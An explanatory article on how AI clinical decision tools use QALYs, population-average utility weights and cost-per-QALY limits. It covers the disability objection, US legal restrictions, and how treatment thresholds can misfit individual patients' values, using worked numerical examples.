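# Aggregate welfare objectives and individual patient judgement in AI clinical decision tools

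## How clinical tools put a number on a good outcome

Clinical decision tools are computer programs that help doctors, patients and hospitals choose between courses of action. Some estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or of a cancer coming back, some recommend a drug or a dose, and some rank people waiting for a donor organ. Many of the newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), which means their makers fit them to large collections of patient records or text instead of writing the rules by hand. Any tool that makes recommendations has to treat some outcomes as better than others, and its designers usually do this with one fixed measure for everybody, such as survival, years of life, or years of life adjusted for health. Patients value those outcomes differently, so a tool using a measure that suits a population on average can recommend the wrong treatment for an individual patient.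 *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) points out that the pioneers of medical decision analysis already saw much of this problem in the 1950s.

### Probabilities and values

To recommend one treatment over another, a doctor or a program needs the probability of each outcome under each treatment and a judgement of how good or bad each outcome is. Records of past patients supply only the probabilities. A hospital database might show that 30 in every 100 men became incontinent after a certain operation, but not how many months of life a man should be willing to give up to stay continent.

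Decision analysis keeps the two inputs apart on purpose. The analyst lists the possible decisions and the outcomes that could follow from each, then gives every outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for its value to the person concerned. The score of an option is

Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

and the analyst picks the option with the highest score. The separation is not perfectly clean. Yu and colleagues show that even the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test rests on choices of value, such as which patients to fit it on and whether to adjust for race. But a perfect estimate of kidney function would still leave the utilities blank.

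The main illustration concerns growth hormone. An eight-year-old boy is below the 3rd percentile for height, has a very low hormone level and carries a mutation in the hormone gene. Treating him is uncontroversial. A fourteen-year-old at the 10th percentile, with a borderline hormone level and no known mutation, is a much harder case. Experts disagree about the diagnostic cut-off, but at least as much of the dispute is about what the treatment is worth. The endocrinologist may weigh two years of daily injections and some rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy may think even 2 cm would be worth it, and the insurer may not. All three could accept the same forecast and still disagree, and a language model can generate arguments for whichever side its user assigns. The older boy's decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best option depends on how the patient values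 the outcomes as well as how probable they are.

A score that ranks patients well by risk may still leave open how to treat them. The CAPRA score for prostate cancer combines five facts known before surgery into a number from 0 to 10, which predicts whether the cancer will return after a surgeon removes the prostate. Lorent, Maalmi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of predictive models to assess the clinical validity and utility*, pooled nine studies with 15,908 patients and found that the score separates higher-risk from lower-risk men reasonably well (0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They then examined what would happen if doctors used it to send low-risk men to monitoring, intermediate-risk men to surgery and high-risk men to radiotherapy with hormones. They could not show any gain in length and quality of life combined. This result is uncertain because the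 pooled studies covered only men who had surgery, so they had to assume how men would fare under the other two treatments.

### The quality-adjusted life year

Lorent and colleagues did their counting in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, the standard unit of health economics. One QALY is one year of life in full health. A year in a worse state counts for less, in proportion to a utility weight on which full health is 1 and death is 0:

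QALYs = Σ (years in a health state × utility weight of that state)

Two years at a weight of 0.5 therefore equal one year in full health.

Thokala, Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effectiveness of out-of-hospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure*, compared standard oxygen with a mask that delivers air under steady pressure, both used by ambulance crews to treat people who can no longer breathe adequately. They estimated that a survivor lives another 2.67 years (after a discount that makes later years count slightly less) at a quality-of-life weight of 0.6, which comes to 1.60 QALYs. In the small trial they used, 9 of 35 patients on standard oxygen died within 30 days, so 74.3% survived, and 0.743 × 1.60 gives an expected 1.19 QALYs per patient. The same trial's data gave 1.13 for the mask. When the team instead used survival estimates from a wider pool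 of trials, the mask's result rose to 1.35, higher than that of standard oxygen.

So better evidence about survival could reverse the ranking, and the team recommended a larger trial if feasible. Both analyses applied the same average weight of 0.6 to every survivor, including those who would rate their own years of breathlessness at 0.3 or 0.9.

### Where the weights come from

Researchers can measure the weight a person gives to a health state in several ways, which do not measure quite the same thing. The simplest is a rating scale, on which the person marks the health state between death and perfect health. This is quick, but the person does not have to give anything up or consider uncertain outcomes.

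In a time trade-off, the interviewer looks for the number of years in full health that a person considers exactly as good as a longer period in worse health. Someone indifferent between 7 years in full health and 10 years on dialysis gives dialysis a weight of 7/10, or 0.7.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. A person chooses between *t* years in the worse state for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of *t* years in normal health and probability 1 − *p* of death. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. That *p* is the weight for the worse state, because normal health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. A person who dislikes gambling will require a higher *p*, so the answer reflects their attitude to risk as well as their view of the illness. Finally, in a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly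 between described states, and researchers fit a statistical model to find the weights that best explain their choices.

Clinics do not have time to take each patient through a time trade-off, so they usually use a questionnaire with a scoring table. In the EQ-5D-5L, a patient reports on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels. The answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit profiles, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (the worst level on everything). An analyst then looks up the profile's utility weight in a table called a value set. The weights are averages from a survey of the public, so the patient's own valuation of her health is not used.

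Rowen and colleagues (2026) published the newest British table of health-state values in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, each of whom valued ten states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and a regression model estimated values for the rest. The worst state had a value of −0.567. A negative value means that the public, on average, judged the state worse than being dead.

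Such tables go out of date, and the Office of Health Economics (OHE) notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the previous British one rested on interviews from 1995. In the new table, anxiety, depression and usual activities count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. The weights given to health states are also higher on average and closer together, which affects which treatments look good. In an invented example, the old table puts an untreated condition at 0.5 and the treated condition at 0.7, while the new table puts them at 0.65 and 0.78. A drug that gives patients ten years in the treated state instead of the untreated one gains 2.0 QALYs on the old table and 1.3 on the new. A drug that leaves the condition as it is but adds two years of life gains 1.0 on the old table and 1.3 on the new. The first drug loses its advantage even though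 patients' reports of their health have not changed.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what treatments to fund, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it will adopt the new table. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, expects that treatments that extend life will generally look more cost-effective, and that those that only improve quality of life will look less so. He writes for the drug companies' trade association, which has an interest in the outcome, but independent work points the same way. Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, re-scored 39 past NICE decisions and concluded that the effect on cost-effectiveness depends on the balance between quality and length of life and "can be very substantial". According to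 NICE, the cancer medicines in that sample became more cost-effective. The sample was small and chosen deliberately rather than at random, so it is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

An average also hides how much people differ. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online method to build a separate EQ-5D-5L value set for each of 874 people, and tested these personal sets against choices held back from the estimation. The sample did not represent the population, so the study does not show how far British patients in general depart from the national value set. It does show that a researcher can build a personal value set without hundreds of interviews.

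### Average values and total benefit

A hypothetical patient can choose between two treatments. Treatment A would give her 10 years in a health state that the value set scores at 0.6. Treatment B would give her 7 years in a better state, scored at 0.8. Having thought about both, she would score the first state at 0.5 and the second at 0.85.

| Weights | Treatment A, 10 years | Treatment B, 7 years | Higher score |
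|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the public | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | A |
| This patient's own | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 | B |

A tool that uses the public's utility weights would recommend A. For this patient that is a mistake by the tool's own standard, because B gives her more quality-adjusted life by her own weights. Her preferences don't have to be unusual for this to happen. A scores higher only if its weight is more than 0.7 of B's. The public's ratio is 0.75 and hers is about 0.59, although her weights differ from the average by only 0.1 for one state and 0.05 for the other. More survival data would not help, because the 10 years with A and the 7 with B are not in dispute. The error comes from applying utility weights averaged over many people to one patient.

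Suppose a hospital has one donor organ and two patients who need it. The first would gain 5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) from a transplant and the second would gain 4. If the hospital aims to maximize total benefit across all possible recipients, it gives the organ to the first patient. The second patient's own ranking of treatments can't determine who should get the organ, because both patients prefer a transplant to going without. If she objects, it must be to the rule for allocating organs, perhaps because she has waited longer or because a difference of one QALY is too small to decide who lives.

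Both cases involve aggregation, but they call for different remedies. In the choice between A and B, the clinician can replace the average weights with the patient's own, and if the two treatments cost about the same, nobody else is worse off. With the organ, someone will go without no matter which weights the hospital uses. Letting each candidate supply her own weights might change who goes without, and would reward whoever reported the larger gain. The hospital therefore has a real reason to use a common table for the organ, since it measures rival candidates on the same scale. In the choice between A and B, where patients aren't competing, the main argument for the table is that it saves time.

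There is some evidence that the public also distinguishes between personal and social questions about health. A value set is based on questions about one's own health, such as how many years of life one would give up to avoid a health problem. OHE observes that when researchers ask instead how the health service should share out care at the end of life, many people favour improving quality of life over extending it. Yet the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. OHE does not regard these findings as contradictory, since the questions are different. But it follows that we cannot simply add up the weights from the personal questions and treat the total as the public's view of a fair division of care.

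### The spending limit per QALY

Health systems adopted the QALY because they have to compare treatments for different diseases when they divide a public budget. A payer can convert a fall in blood glucose and the shrinkage of a tumour, which doctors can't compare directly, into QALYs and see what each QALY costs. That cost matters because of opportunity cost, the benefit the same money would have brought elsewhere. A million pounds buys 20 QALYs at £50,000 each or 40 at £25,000 each. If the health service spends the money on the 20, other patients lose the 40, and no one in the consulting room can identify those patients.

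Payers therefore set a limit on what they will spend per QALY. An analyst can divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs and compare the result with the limit, or can convert everything into money:

net monetary benefit = (QALYs × limit per QALY) − cost

Thokala and colleagues used a limit of £20,000, the usual figure in 2021. On the small trial's data, standard oxygen had a net benefit of 1.190 × £20,000 − £15,201, or about £8,600 per patient, compared with about £7,700 for the mask, so standard oxygen ranked higher despite costing slightly more. With a limit below £5,000, the mask ranked higher in most runs of the model. Like the utility weights, the limit is a value judgement, and changing either can reverse a ranking without any change in the medical evidence.

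For most of its history NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees would pass a medicine costing less than £20,000 per QALY, also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation between the two figures, and did not count a medicine above £30,000 as cost-effective. Since April 2026 the range has been £25,000 to £35,000. NICE applies the new range only in technology appraisals, the process that covers most new medicines, and does not routinely reopen past refusals. It expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. A separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 still applies to treatments for ultra-rare diseases, so the NHS will pay several times more per QALY when very few patients need the treatment.

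*Prescription Drugs*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Merron, 2026), presents the recent rise in the limit as part of a trade deal on pharmaceuticals with the United States. The rise did not come from a measurement of how much health the NHS loses elsewhere when it spends another £25,000 on a medicine. NICE defends the government's role by arguing that elected ministers should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. That is a reasonable answer to who should choose the figure, but it gives no reason to think the figure matches the health lost. Unless the budget grows enough to cover the extra spending, each additional medicine that passes the higher limit takes money from other care.

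Two NICE decisions from September 2026 show how the limit is applied. Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, reported draft guidance that rejected the twice-yearly injection as poor value for money, although NICE accepted that it reduces the risk of HIV more than daily tablets do. *AstraZeneca-Daiichi get nod for NHS to use breast cancer drug in England* (Reuters, 2026) reported that NICE had approved Enhertu, a drug for an advanced form of breast cancer, after an earlier refusal on cost. About 1,000 women a year will be eligible. The approval followed the changes in NICE's methods and rested on 2022 trial data that showed about six months of extra survival in some patients. The companies did not disclose the agreed terms, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the changes in method and how much to the price.

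A woman affected by the earlier refusal could not have answered it by saying that she valued six months more highly than the public does, because the refusal concerned total benefit and her claim competed with those of other patients. NICE acknowledges that many of its questions involve social value judgements, and it holds public dialogues to inform them. The next dialogue will be about AI. People have long disputed whether the QALY is a fair unit for such judgements, particularly over disability and age.

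### Shared decision-making

After a health system decides what to fund, clinicians and patients usually still have to choose among the funded options, and the individual patient's values matter again. In shared decision-making, they choose together. The clinician contributes evidence about what each option is likely to do, and the patient contributes her aims and her view of the outcomes. Decision analysis divides the work in the same way, but uses a table of weights instead of a conversation.

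NICE's *Weekly insulin jab could cut injections*, an announcement of August 2026, concerns a once-weekly insulin for type 2 diabetes. It controls blood glucose, the usual clinical measure, about as well as daily insulins do. The difference is in daily life, since the weekly insulin requires 52 injections a year instead of 365, and fewer carer visits for someone who cannot inject alone. The final draft guidance considers both the patient's needs and the budget. It advises clinicians and patients to discuss the advantages and drawbacks of the suitable options together, then choose the least expensive one that meets the person's needs, so cost decides only among treatments they have already found acceptable.

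Not every decision leaves room for this. A patient whom an ambulance crew finds in respiratory failure cannot discuss how she weighs two years of breathlessness, and an average weight may be the best anyone can do for her. When there is time to talk, much depends on how far the software has settled the question before the conversation starts. A risk calculator may come with a treatment threshold, the predicted risk above which it recommends acting, and that threshold implies a view of how bad the disease is compared with the treatment. Some programs use patient records to learn a treatment policy, a rule that chooses a treatment at each step from the patient's condition. What they learn depends on the reward function, the numerical score that their designers chose for them to maximise. Language models give advice without displaying any measure. Organ allocation scores, triage rules for intensive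 care, and the models that hospitals and insurers use to select people for extra care or decide what to cover all deal with competing claims. A small group of value-flexible tools takes the patient's own weights as an input, so the patient in the table above could enter 0.5 and 0.85 and see B move to the top.

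## What the QALY assumes and whom it misdescribes

Entering a patient's own utility weights removes one source of error from a tool, but the tool still multiplies each weight by a number of years and adds up the results. That arithmetic suits only people whose preferences have a particular shape. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* gives the general form of the model as

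U(Q, T) = H(Q) × L(T)

where Q is a health state, T is the time a person spends in it, H is the value of the state and L is the value of the length of life. The ordinary QALY replaces L(T) with T itself, so ten years count exactly ten times as much as one. It follows that a year in a given state has the same value whether it is the first or the tenth, and whatever came before it. A person must also be willing to give up the same share of a short life as of a long one in return for full health. And she must be indifferent between a certain number of quality-adjusted years and a gamble with the same average.

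### How long a state lasts

A patient might accept three months of severe pain in bed to settle her affairs and see her family, but refuse three years of it. She ranks three months above both immediate death and three years. No single utility weight can produce that ranking. If the weight is positive, three years score higher than three months, and if it is negative, immediate death scores higher than both. Researchers use the term "maximal endurable time" for the point beyond which more time in a health state makes things worse.

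Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults as they chose between health states of different lengths. Almost half preferred a very poor state to immediate death but wanted less time in it rather than more, with tipping points between three months and two years. The team recruited for variety, so this share can't be generalised to the population. Abellan (2024) reports that the average rate of this pattern per health state was about 22% when people made choices and 34% when they ranked the options. The pattern appeared in states of moderate severity. People tend to reject the very worst states at any length, and a negative weight can represent that preference well enough. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for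 health and duration*, likewise found that the value of moderate and severe states falls as they last longer.

The QALY also doesn't account for dates that matter to a patient. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has a daughter who will marry in 18 months. By the woman's own quality weights, a gentle treatment would give her 15 months at 0.9, or about 1.13 QALYs, and a harsh one would give her 24 months at 0.5, or 1.0. A tool that adds up QALYs recommends the gentle treatment, with which she would die three months before the wedding. The fault is in the addition, which counts the month of the wedding like any other month.

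Wishes of this kind are fairly common. In *Back to the future*, van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2016) put time trade-off questions to 1,067 Dutch adults and then asked whether they had been thinking of an event to witness or an age to reach. About 16% had, and in 62% of those cases the event concerned children or grandchildren. With other traits held constant, respondents who had such a goal in mind gave up 0.58 fewer years out of ten, which raises the resulting utility weight by about 0.06. This shift is small for a national table, but differences of about this size were enough to reverse the recommendation for the patient choosing between treatments A and B. The interview also wrongly records the wish as a higher weight for the illness, so the weight is out of date after the wedding even if the illness has not changed.

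### Shares of life and attitudes to risk

If a person gives dialysis a weight of 0.7, the formula implies that she would give up nine years out of thirty to be healthy, and 3.6 months out of her last twelve. Economists call this assumption constant proportional trade-off. A man who would have traded three years out of ten when he was younger, but would not give up a week of his last year, violates it.

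Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, found a robust violation of the rule that a health state's weight doesn't depend on how long the state lasts, with higher weights for longer periods. Most earlier studies had found lower weights for longer periods, as did *The time horizon matters*, in which 101 people valued a severe state at 0.39 over ten years and at 0.33 over a period based on life expectancy. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, finds no systematic direction across studies. A software designer therefore can't apply a standard correction for length of life, since nobody knows whether it should raise or lower the weights for a given patient.

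Even a patient who would give up a constant share of her remaining years for full health may not fit the formula. Suppose later years matter less to her than earlier ones, so that the value of a period of life rises with the square root of its length. She is indifferent between seven healthy years and ten on dialysis, and would give up the same 30% of any other period. Her weight for dialysis is then √0.7, or about 0.84, so a tool that uses 0.7 undervalues life on dialysis by her own standards.

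The same patient also dislikes gambling with her life. An operation offers an even chance of 24 healthy years or death in the operating theatre, and without it she has ten healthy years for certain. The tool scores the operation at 0.5 × 24 = 12 and the alternative at 10, so it recommends the operation. On her own scale the operation is worth 0.5 × √24, or about 2.4, and the ten certain years are worth √10, or about 3.2. She would refuse the operation, and the tool has no input where she could explain why.

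Attitudes to risk vary. Van Nooten's team measured willingness to take health risks with a questionnaire on which scores can run from 13 to 91, and their respondents scored from 15 to 84. Those with higher scores gave up more years in the trade-off, though only about 0.17 of a year more for every ten points. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018) note in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* that conventional QALY models leave this out. A patient who judges every outcome against her present health may reasonably turn down a treatment that improves health on average.

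Some people care more about length of life than others. In *“Married with children” the influence of significant others in TTO exercises*, 599 respondents said they would prefer a shorter life in perfect health and 468 a longer one in imperfect health. For the worst of three health states, the first group gave up 6.0 years out of ten and the second 5.15, which gives weights of 0.40 and about 0.49. According to *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, five independent research centres found that people who place more value on prolonging life give up fewer years. The division may be sharper among the seriously ill. Swetz, Stulak and colleagues (2012), in *Management of Advanced Heart Failure in the Elderly*, cite a study in which 60% of patients with advanced heart failure strongly favoured either quality of life or survival. An average weight would fall between these two groups and match the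 preferences of few of those patients.

A defender of the QALY can fairly answer that some of these departures come from the questions rather than the preferences. One thoughtful participant in the Australian interviews preferred three years in the worst possible state to immediate death, but preferred immediate death to six months in a milder state. The participant was thinking of family in one case and of a quick heart attack in the other. Some participants ignored any health problem that both options shared, even when one option lasted much longer, so they were not multiplying health by time. Errors in opposite directions may also partly cancel out in a national budget.

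One patient's departures from the QALY's assumptions don't cancel out, and a tool can't infer them from her record. Van Nooten's full statistical model included age, family, beliefs about ageing and death, risk attitude and life events, and it explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. A clinician has to ask the patient to find out about an event such as a wedding.

### Patients' ratings and the public's

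People who live with a chronic illness or disability often rate their own health higher than the public rates the same condition from a written description. This is partly because they adapt by acquiring skills and equipment, changing their plans and finding new things to enjoy. Survey respondents are more likely to imagine the shock of falling ill, and to focus on what they would lose while overlooking the parts of life that would stay the same.

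In *Reporting and valuing one’s own health*, patients with chronic conditions explained why they would not give up any years of life for full health. Many said that their lives were good and their problems limited. Others wanted to see their children grow up. One, who had diabetes and poor sight, thought it would be "very egoistic" to choose five years in full health over ten in their current health, because of the children and grandchildren. A refusal to trade gives a utility weight of 1, the same as full health. This patient refused out of a sense of duty to other people, so the weight is weak evidence of what diabetes is like.

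A higher quality-of-life rating for a condition strengthens patients' claim to life-saving treatment but weakens their claim to a cure, and the effects can be large. Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.6 and the people who have it rate it at 0.85. Extending the life of someone with the condition by ten years yields 6 QALYs on the public's rating and 8.5 on the patients'. A cure that leaves length of life unchanged yields 4 QALYs over ten years on the public's rating, but only 1.5 on the patients'. PIPC, an American advocacy group that opposes the QALY, itself says that disabled people with good support, who report a high quality of life, may find it hard to show that a treatment helps them.

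Supporters of using the public's ratings argue that the public pays for the care, that anyone might need it, and that adaptation can involve lowered expectations as well as real recovery. A person who has stopped hoping to work again may report that she is content, but that may not mean restoring her ability to work is worth little. Supporters of using patients' ratings argue that patients know the condition and the public is guessing. Experience doesn't always make a state look better, however. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) gave a description of depression to 159 people in Germany and found that those who had never been depressed were less likely to show a maximal endurable time than those who had. The inexperienced respondents may have missed how depression wears a person down. Both samples were convenience samples, so the result is only suggestive.

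When a patient is choosing for herself, the dispute matters little, because she, not the public, will live with the result. Yu and colleagues observe that applying a group's utilities to an individual raises a question about her autonomy. Swetz and colleagues list six conditions that others have proposed for the legitimate use of QALYs, including that community preferences can stand in for individual ones and that doctors will not treat QALYs as clinical maxims. A program that turns an average QALY score directly into advice seems unable to meet the second of these two conditions. However, a patient who must decide today whether to accept a colostomy has no more experience of living with one than the survey respondents had, so her first guess may be as pessimistic as theirs. She can still learn from patients who have one and decide how far their experience applies to her.

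### The disability objection

Changing the weights does not remove the problem when patients compete for treatment. Suppose two people arrive with the same emergency and the hospital can save only one, who would then live for ten years. The first would live in full health, gaining 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs. The second has a long-standing disability with a weight of 0.6, so she would gain 6. A hospital that maximises total benefit would save the first, although the treatment works equally well for both and both want to live. If it used the disabled patient's own rating of 0.95, she would gain 9.5 QALYs and the hospital would still save the other patient.

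The philosopher John Harris made this objection in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). He objected to using QALYs to decide which patients to treat, though he accepted using them to choose between treatments for the same patient. I may prefer a short healthy life to a longer one in pain, but it doesn't follow that your healthy life is worth more than my painful one. Each of us stands to lose the rest of our life, and Harris held that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so. He described the QALY rule as a form of double jeopardy, because a person first suffers the misfortune of becoming disabled, and under the rule her disability then becomes a reason to let her die.

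Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). They asked what a self-interested person would choose if she did not know which patient she would be. In the case above, she has an even chance of being either. Her expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs if the hospital always saves the patient in full health, 0.5 × 6 = 3 if it always saves the disabled patient, and 4 if it tosses a coin. She would therefore pick the QALY rule, and they argued that a rule everyone would pick from an impartial position can hardly be unfair to those who later lose by it.

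Harris answered that her chance of surviving is one half under all three rules, so if she wants to survive, she has no reason to prefer the QALY rule to the coin. Singer and his colleagues replied that she could still consistently choose the QALY rule. I think both sides are right about the person they have in mind, and that they disagree about what she cares about. The argument of Singer and his colleagues depends on her regarding ten years with the disability as worth six without it. If she knew that she would come to rate those years at 0.95, she could expect 5 quality-adjusted years under the QALY rule and 4.875 under the coin, and many people would give up an eighth of a quality-adjusted year for a procedure that treats both patients alike.

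Defenders of the QALY have another, stronger argument. If a year with a disability counts for as much as a year without it, then preventing or curing the disability appears to bring no benefit. Harris can reply that the disabled patient may want a cure very much and still have an equal claim to be saved without one. That seems correct, but it implies that one number cannot measure both the benefit of a cure and the strength of a claim to rescue.

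John Broome reached a similar position from the theory of value in *Good, Fairness and QALYs* (1988) and *Qalys* (1993). He treats QALYs as an attempt to measure how much good a treatment does. For one person, the measure works only under conditions like those at the start of this section. Comparing two people also requires assuming that a year in full health does as much good to one as to the other. Even an accurate measure would not settle who should get the treatment, because people may have claims to it and fairness concerns how well we meet those claims. When only one person can have the treatment, a lottery at least gives each claimant a chance. On this view, a hospital can accept that one rescue would do more good by its measure and still think it unfair to pass over disabled patients every time.

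### Equal-value years and severity weights

The best-known fix is the equal value of life-years gained. It gives every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's health, and still counts improvements in quality of life during the years patients would have lived anyway. If the common weight is 1, both patients in the emergency score 10. Families USA (2024), a consumer health group, urged the American government to confirm that payers could use this measure to set fair drug prices.

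The equal-value score ignores the quality of the added years. Suppose two drugs each give a dying patient ten more years, one at a quality weight of 0.6 and the other in full health. Both score 10, although every patient would choose the second. This can do harm in a decision about one person. If the patient choosing between A and B would otherwise die at once, all her years with either treatment are added years, and the score favours A by 10 to 7, although B was better by her own weights. The measure protects disabled patients when they compete with others, but it would override this patient's own judgement about her quality of life even though she is competing with no one.

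Not all disability groups have accepted the equal-value measure. PIPC says it only partly reduces the problem with life extension, and only if insurers use it, and that it still undervalues improvements in quality of life. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), from a disability rights law centre, argues that using the QALY is unlawful even when analysts report equal-value figures beside it. A brief from the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, describes several other methods, including some that modify the QALY and some that don't use it.

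Severity weights address a different complaint, that the QALY leaves out how badly off people are before treatment. *Severity and Temporality in Healthcare Priority Setting* argues that a payer should accept a higher cost per QALY for a condition that takes away 20 years of healthy life than for one that takes away 12. Weighting by severity reduces the total number of QALYs gained. If a health service multiplies the gains of severely ill patients by 1.5, it will choose 4 QALYs for them, which count as 6, over 5 QALYs for other people.

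Severity weighting does little for the disabled patient in the emergency. If the service measures severity against ten years of healthy life, both patients are about to lose everything, so they receive the same weight and their scores become 15 and 9. If it instead measures what each patient would lose in the emergency, the disabled patient may get a lower weight, because they have only 6 QALYs to lose.

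### Legal limits in the United States

American law has taken up the objection in three places. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended (quoted in a letter to the government from AAFA, 2023, an asthma and allergy charity). The same passage bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The ban applies to thresholds, so researchers may still calculate QALYs. Restating the threshold as net monetary benefit would probably not avoid the ban, since the formula still includes the threshold per QALY.

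The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars officials negotiating Medicare drug prices from using evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending the life of someone who is younger, not disabled or not terminally ill.

The broadest rule that applies to clinical software comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024) revised the Section 504 regulations, effective 8 July 2024. The new § 84.57, *Value assessment methods* (2024), forbids these organisations to deny someone a service, or give them an unequal opportunity to receive it, by using a tool or measure that "discounts the value of life extension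 on the basis of disability". The rule covers eligibility, referral, provision and withdrawal. It also covers actions taken through contracts and licences, so a hospital that buys its software from another company is still bound by it.

The words "life extension" narrow the rule's scope. AAFA had pointed out during the consultation that the Affordable Care Act has no such limit. Families USA read the proposed rule as not restricting other measures, and HHS kept the narrower wording. NAMD (2023), which represents the directors of the state Medicaid programmes for people on low incomes, told HHS that the proposal would affect how their agencies assess value.

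Section 84.57 appears to still be in force. On 23 September 2026 a federal court in Texas struck out parts of the 2024 rule, at the joint request of the government and the states that had sued it. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS’ Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists provisions on the duty to serve disabled people in the community instead of in institutions, and § 84.57 is not among them. Disability groups had said in the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations* (2026) that the proposed order would leave the rest of the rule untouched. A change in May 2026 postponed the deadlines for accessible websites and apps but, according to Mondaq's *Health And Human Services Follows Department Of Justice's Lead* (2026), did not relieve anyone of their other duties.

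On their wording, the three provisions would reach different parts of a tool:

| Use in a tool | Provision most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Medicare software refuses coverage above a fixed cost per QALY | Affordable Care Act |
| A model for Medicare price negotiations counts a disabled person's added years for less | Inflation Reduction Act |
| A hospital ranks patients by predicted years multiplied by a utility weight that is lower for disability | § 84.57 |
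| A hospital's program uses such a weight to withhold a life-extending treatment from one disabled patient | § 84.57 |
| A private hospital's program compares treatments that affect only quality of life | Probably none of the three |
| A patient enters her own weights to compare treatments open to her | Probably none of the three |

The text of § 84.57 does not clearly settle whether a score based on predicted survival alone is allowed. Such a score contains no utility weight and counts each year equally, but a disability that shortens life will still lower a patient's rank. Someone could argue that the score discounts nothing and only counts fewer years, or that it gives the patient an unequal opportunity because of her disability.

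## From a risk estimate to a recommendation: thresholds and QALY models

Many clinical tools estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some medical event, and recommend action when that probability passes a treatment threshold. A program that reads mammograms might estimate a 6% probability of cancer and recommend a biopsy because its threshold is 3%. The threshold depends on how much treatment helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who don't, and patients disagree about both.

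### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, in QALYs, compared with leaving her untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it, including side effects, worry and lost time. Nobody knows yet which kind of patient she is, so the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment does more good than harm when

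p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, and therefore

p > H / (B + H)

The expression on the right is the threshold. It does not include the patient's own risk, so a more accurate prediction model does not change it.

Suppose a treatment gives 0.40 QALY, nearly five months in full health, to a patient who has the disease, and takes 0.02 QALY, about a week, from one who does not. The threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or 4.8%. Another patient minds the side effects more than most people do and would count them as a loss of 0.08 QALY, about a month. With the same B, her threshold is 0.08 / 0.48, or 16.7%. If her risk is 10%, the two sets of values lead to opposite advice:

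| | Tool's average values | Patient's own values |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if diseased (B) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harm if not diseased (H) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Threshold | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Expected gain at 10% risk | 0.040 − 0.018 = +0.022 | 0.040 − 0.072 = −0.032 |
| Advice | Treat | Do not treat |

The tool recommends a treatment that, by her own values, leaves her worse off by 0.032 QALY, or about 12 days in full health. Her risk estimate is correct, but the tool has again applied average values to one patient. This mistake is harder to notice here than in a table of utility weights, because the screen may show only the word "treat". The two sets of values lead to different recommendations only for patients whose risk lies between 4.8% and 16.7%. Below that range neither supports treatment, and above it both do.

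The same inequality also lets us work out the trade-off that a threshold implies. At the threshold, p / (1 − p) equals H / B, so a threshold of 4.8% implies that the benefit of one needed treatment offsets the harm of 20 unnecessary ones, and a threshold of 16.7% implies that it offsets the harm of five. *Endothelin-1 in combination with CRB-65 enhance risk stratification in COVID-19 patients* likewise interprets a 20% threshold for predicting intensive care as accepting four false alerts for each true one. A threshold of 10% for starting a drug to prevent heart attacks would imply a ratio of nine to one. For a preventive drug, B is smaller than the whole loss from a heart attack, because the heart attack may happen despite treatment.

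### Thresholds chosen for accuracy

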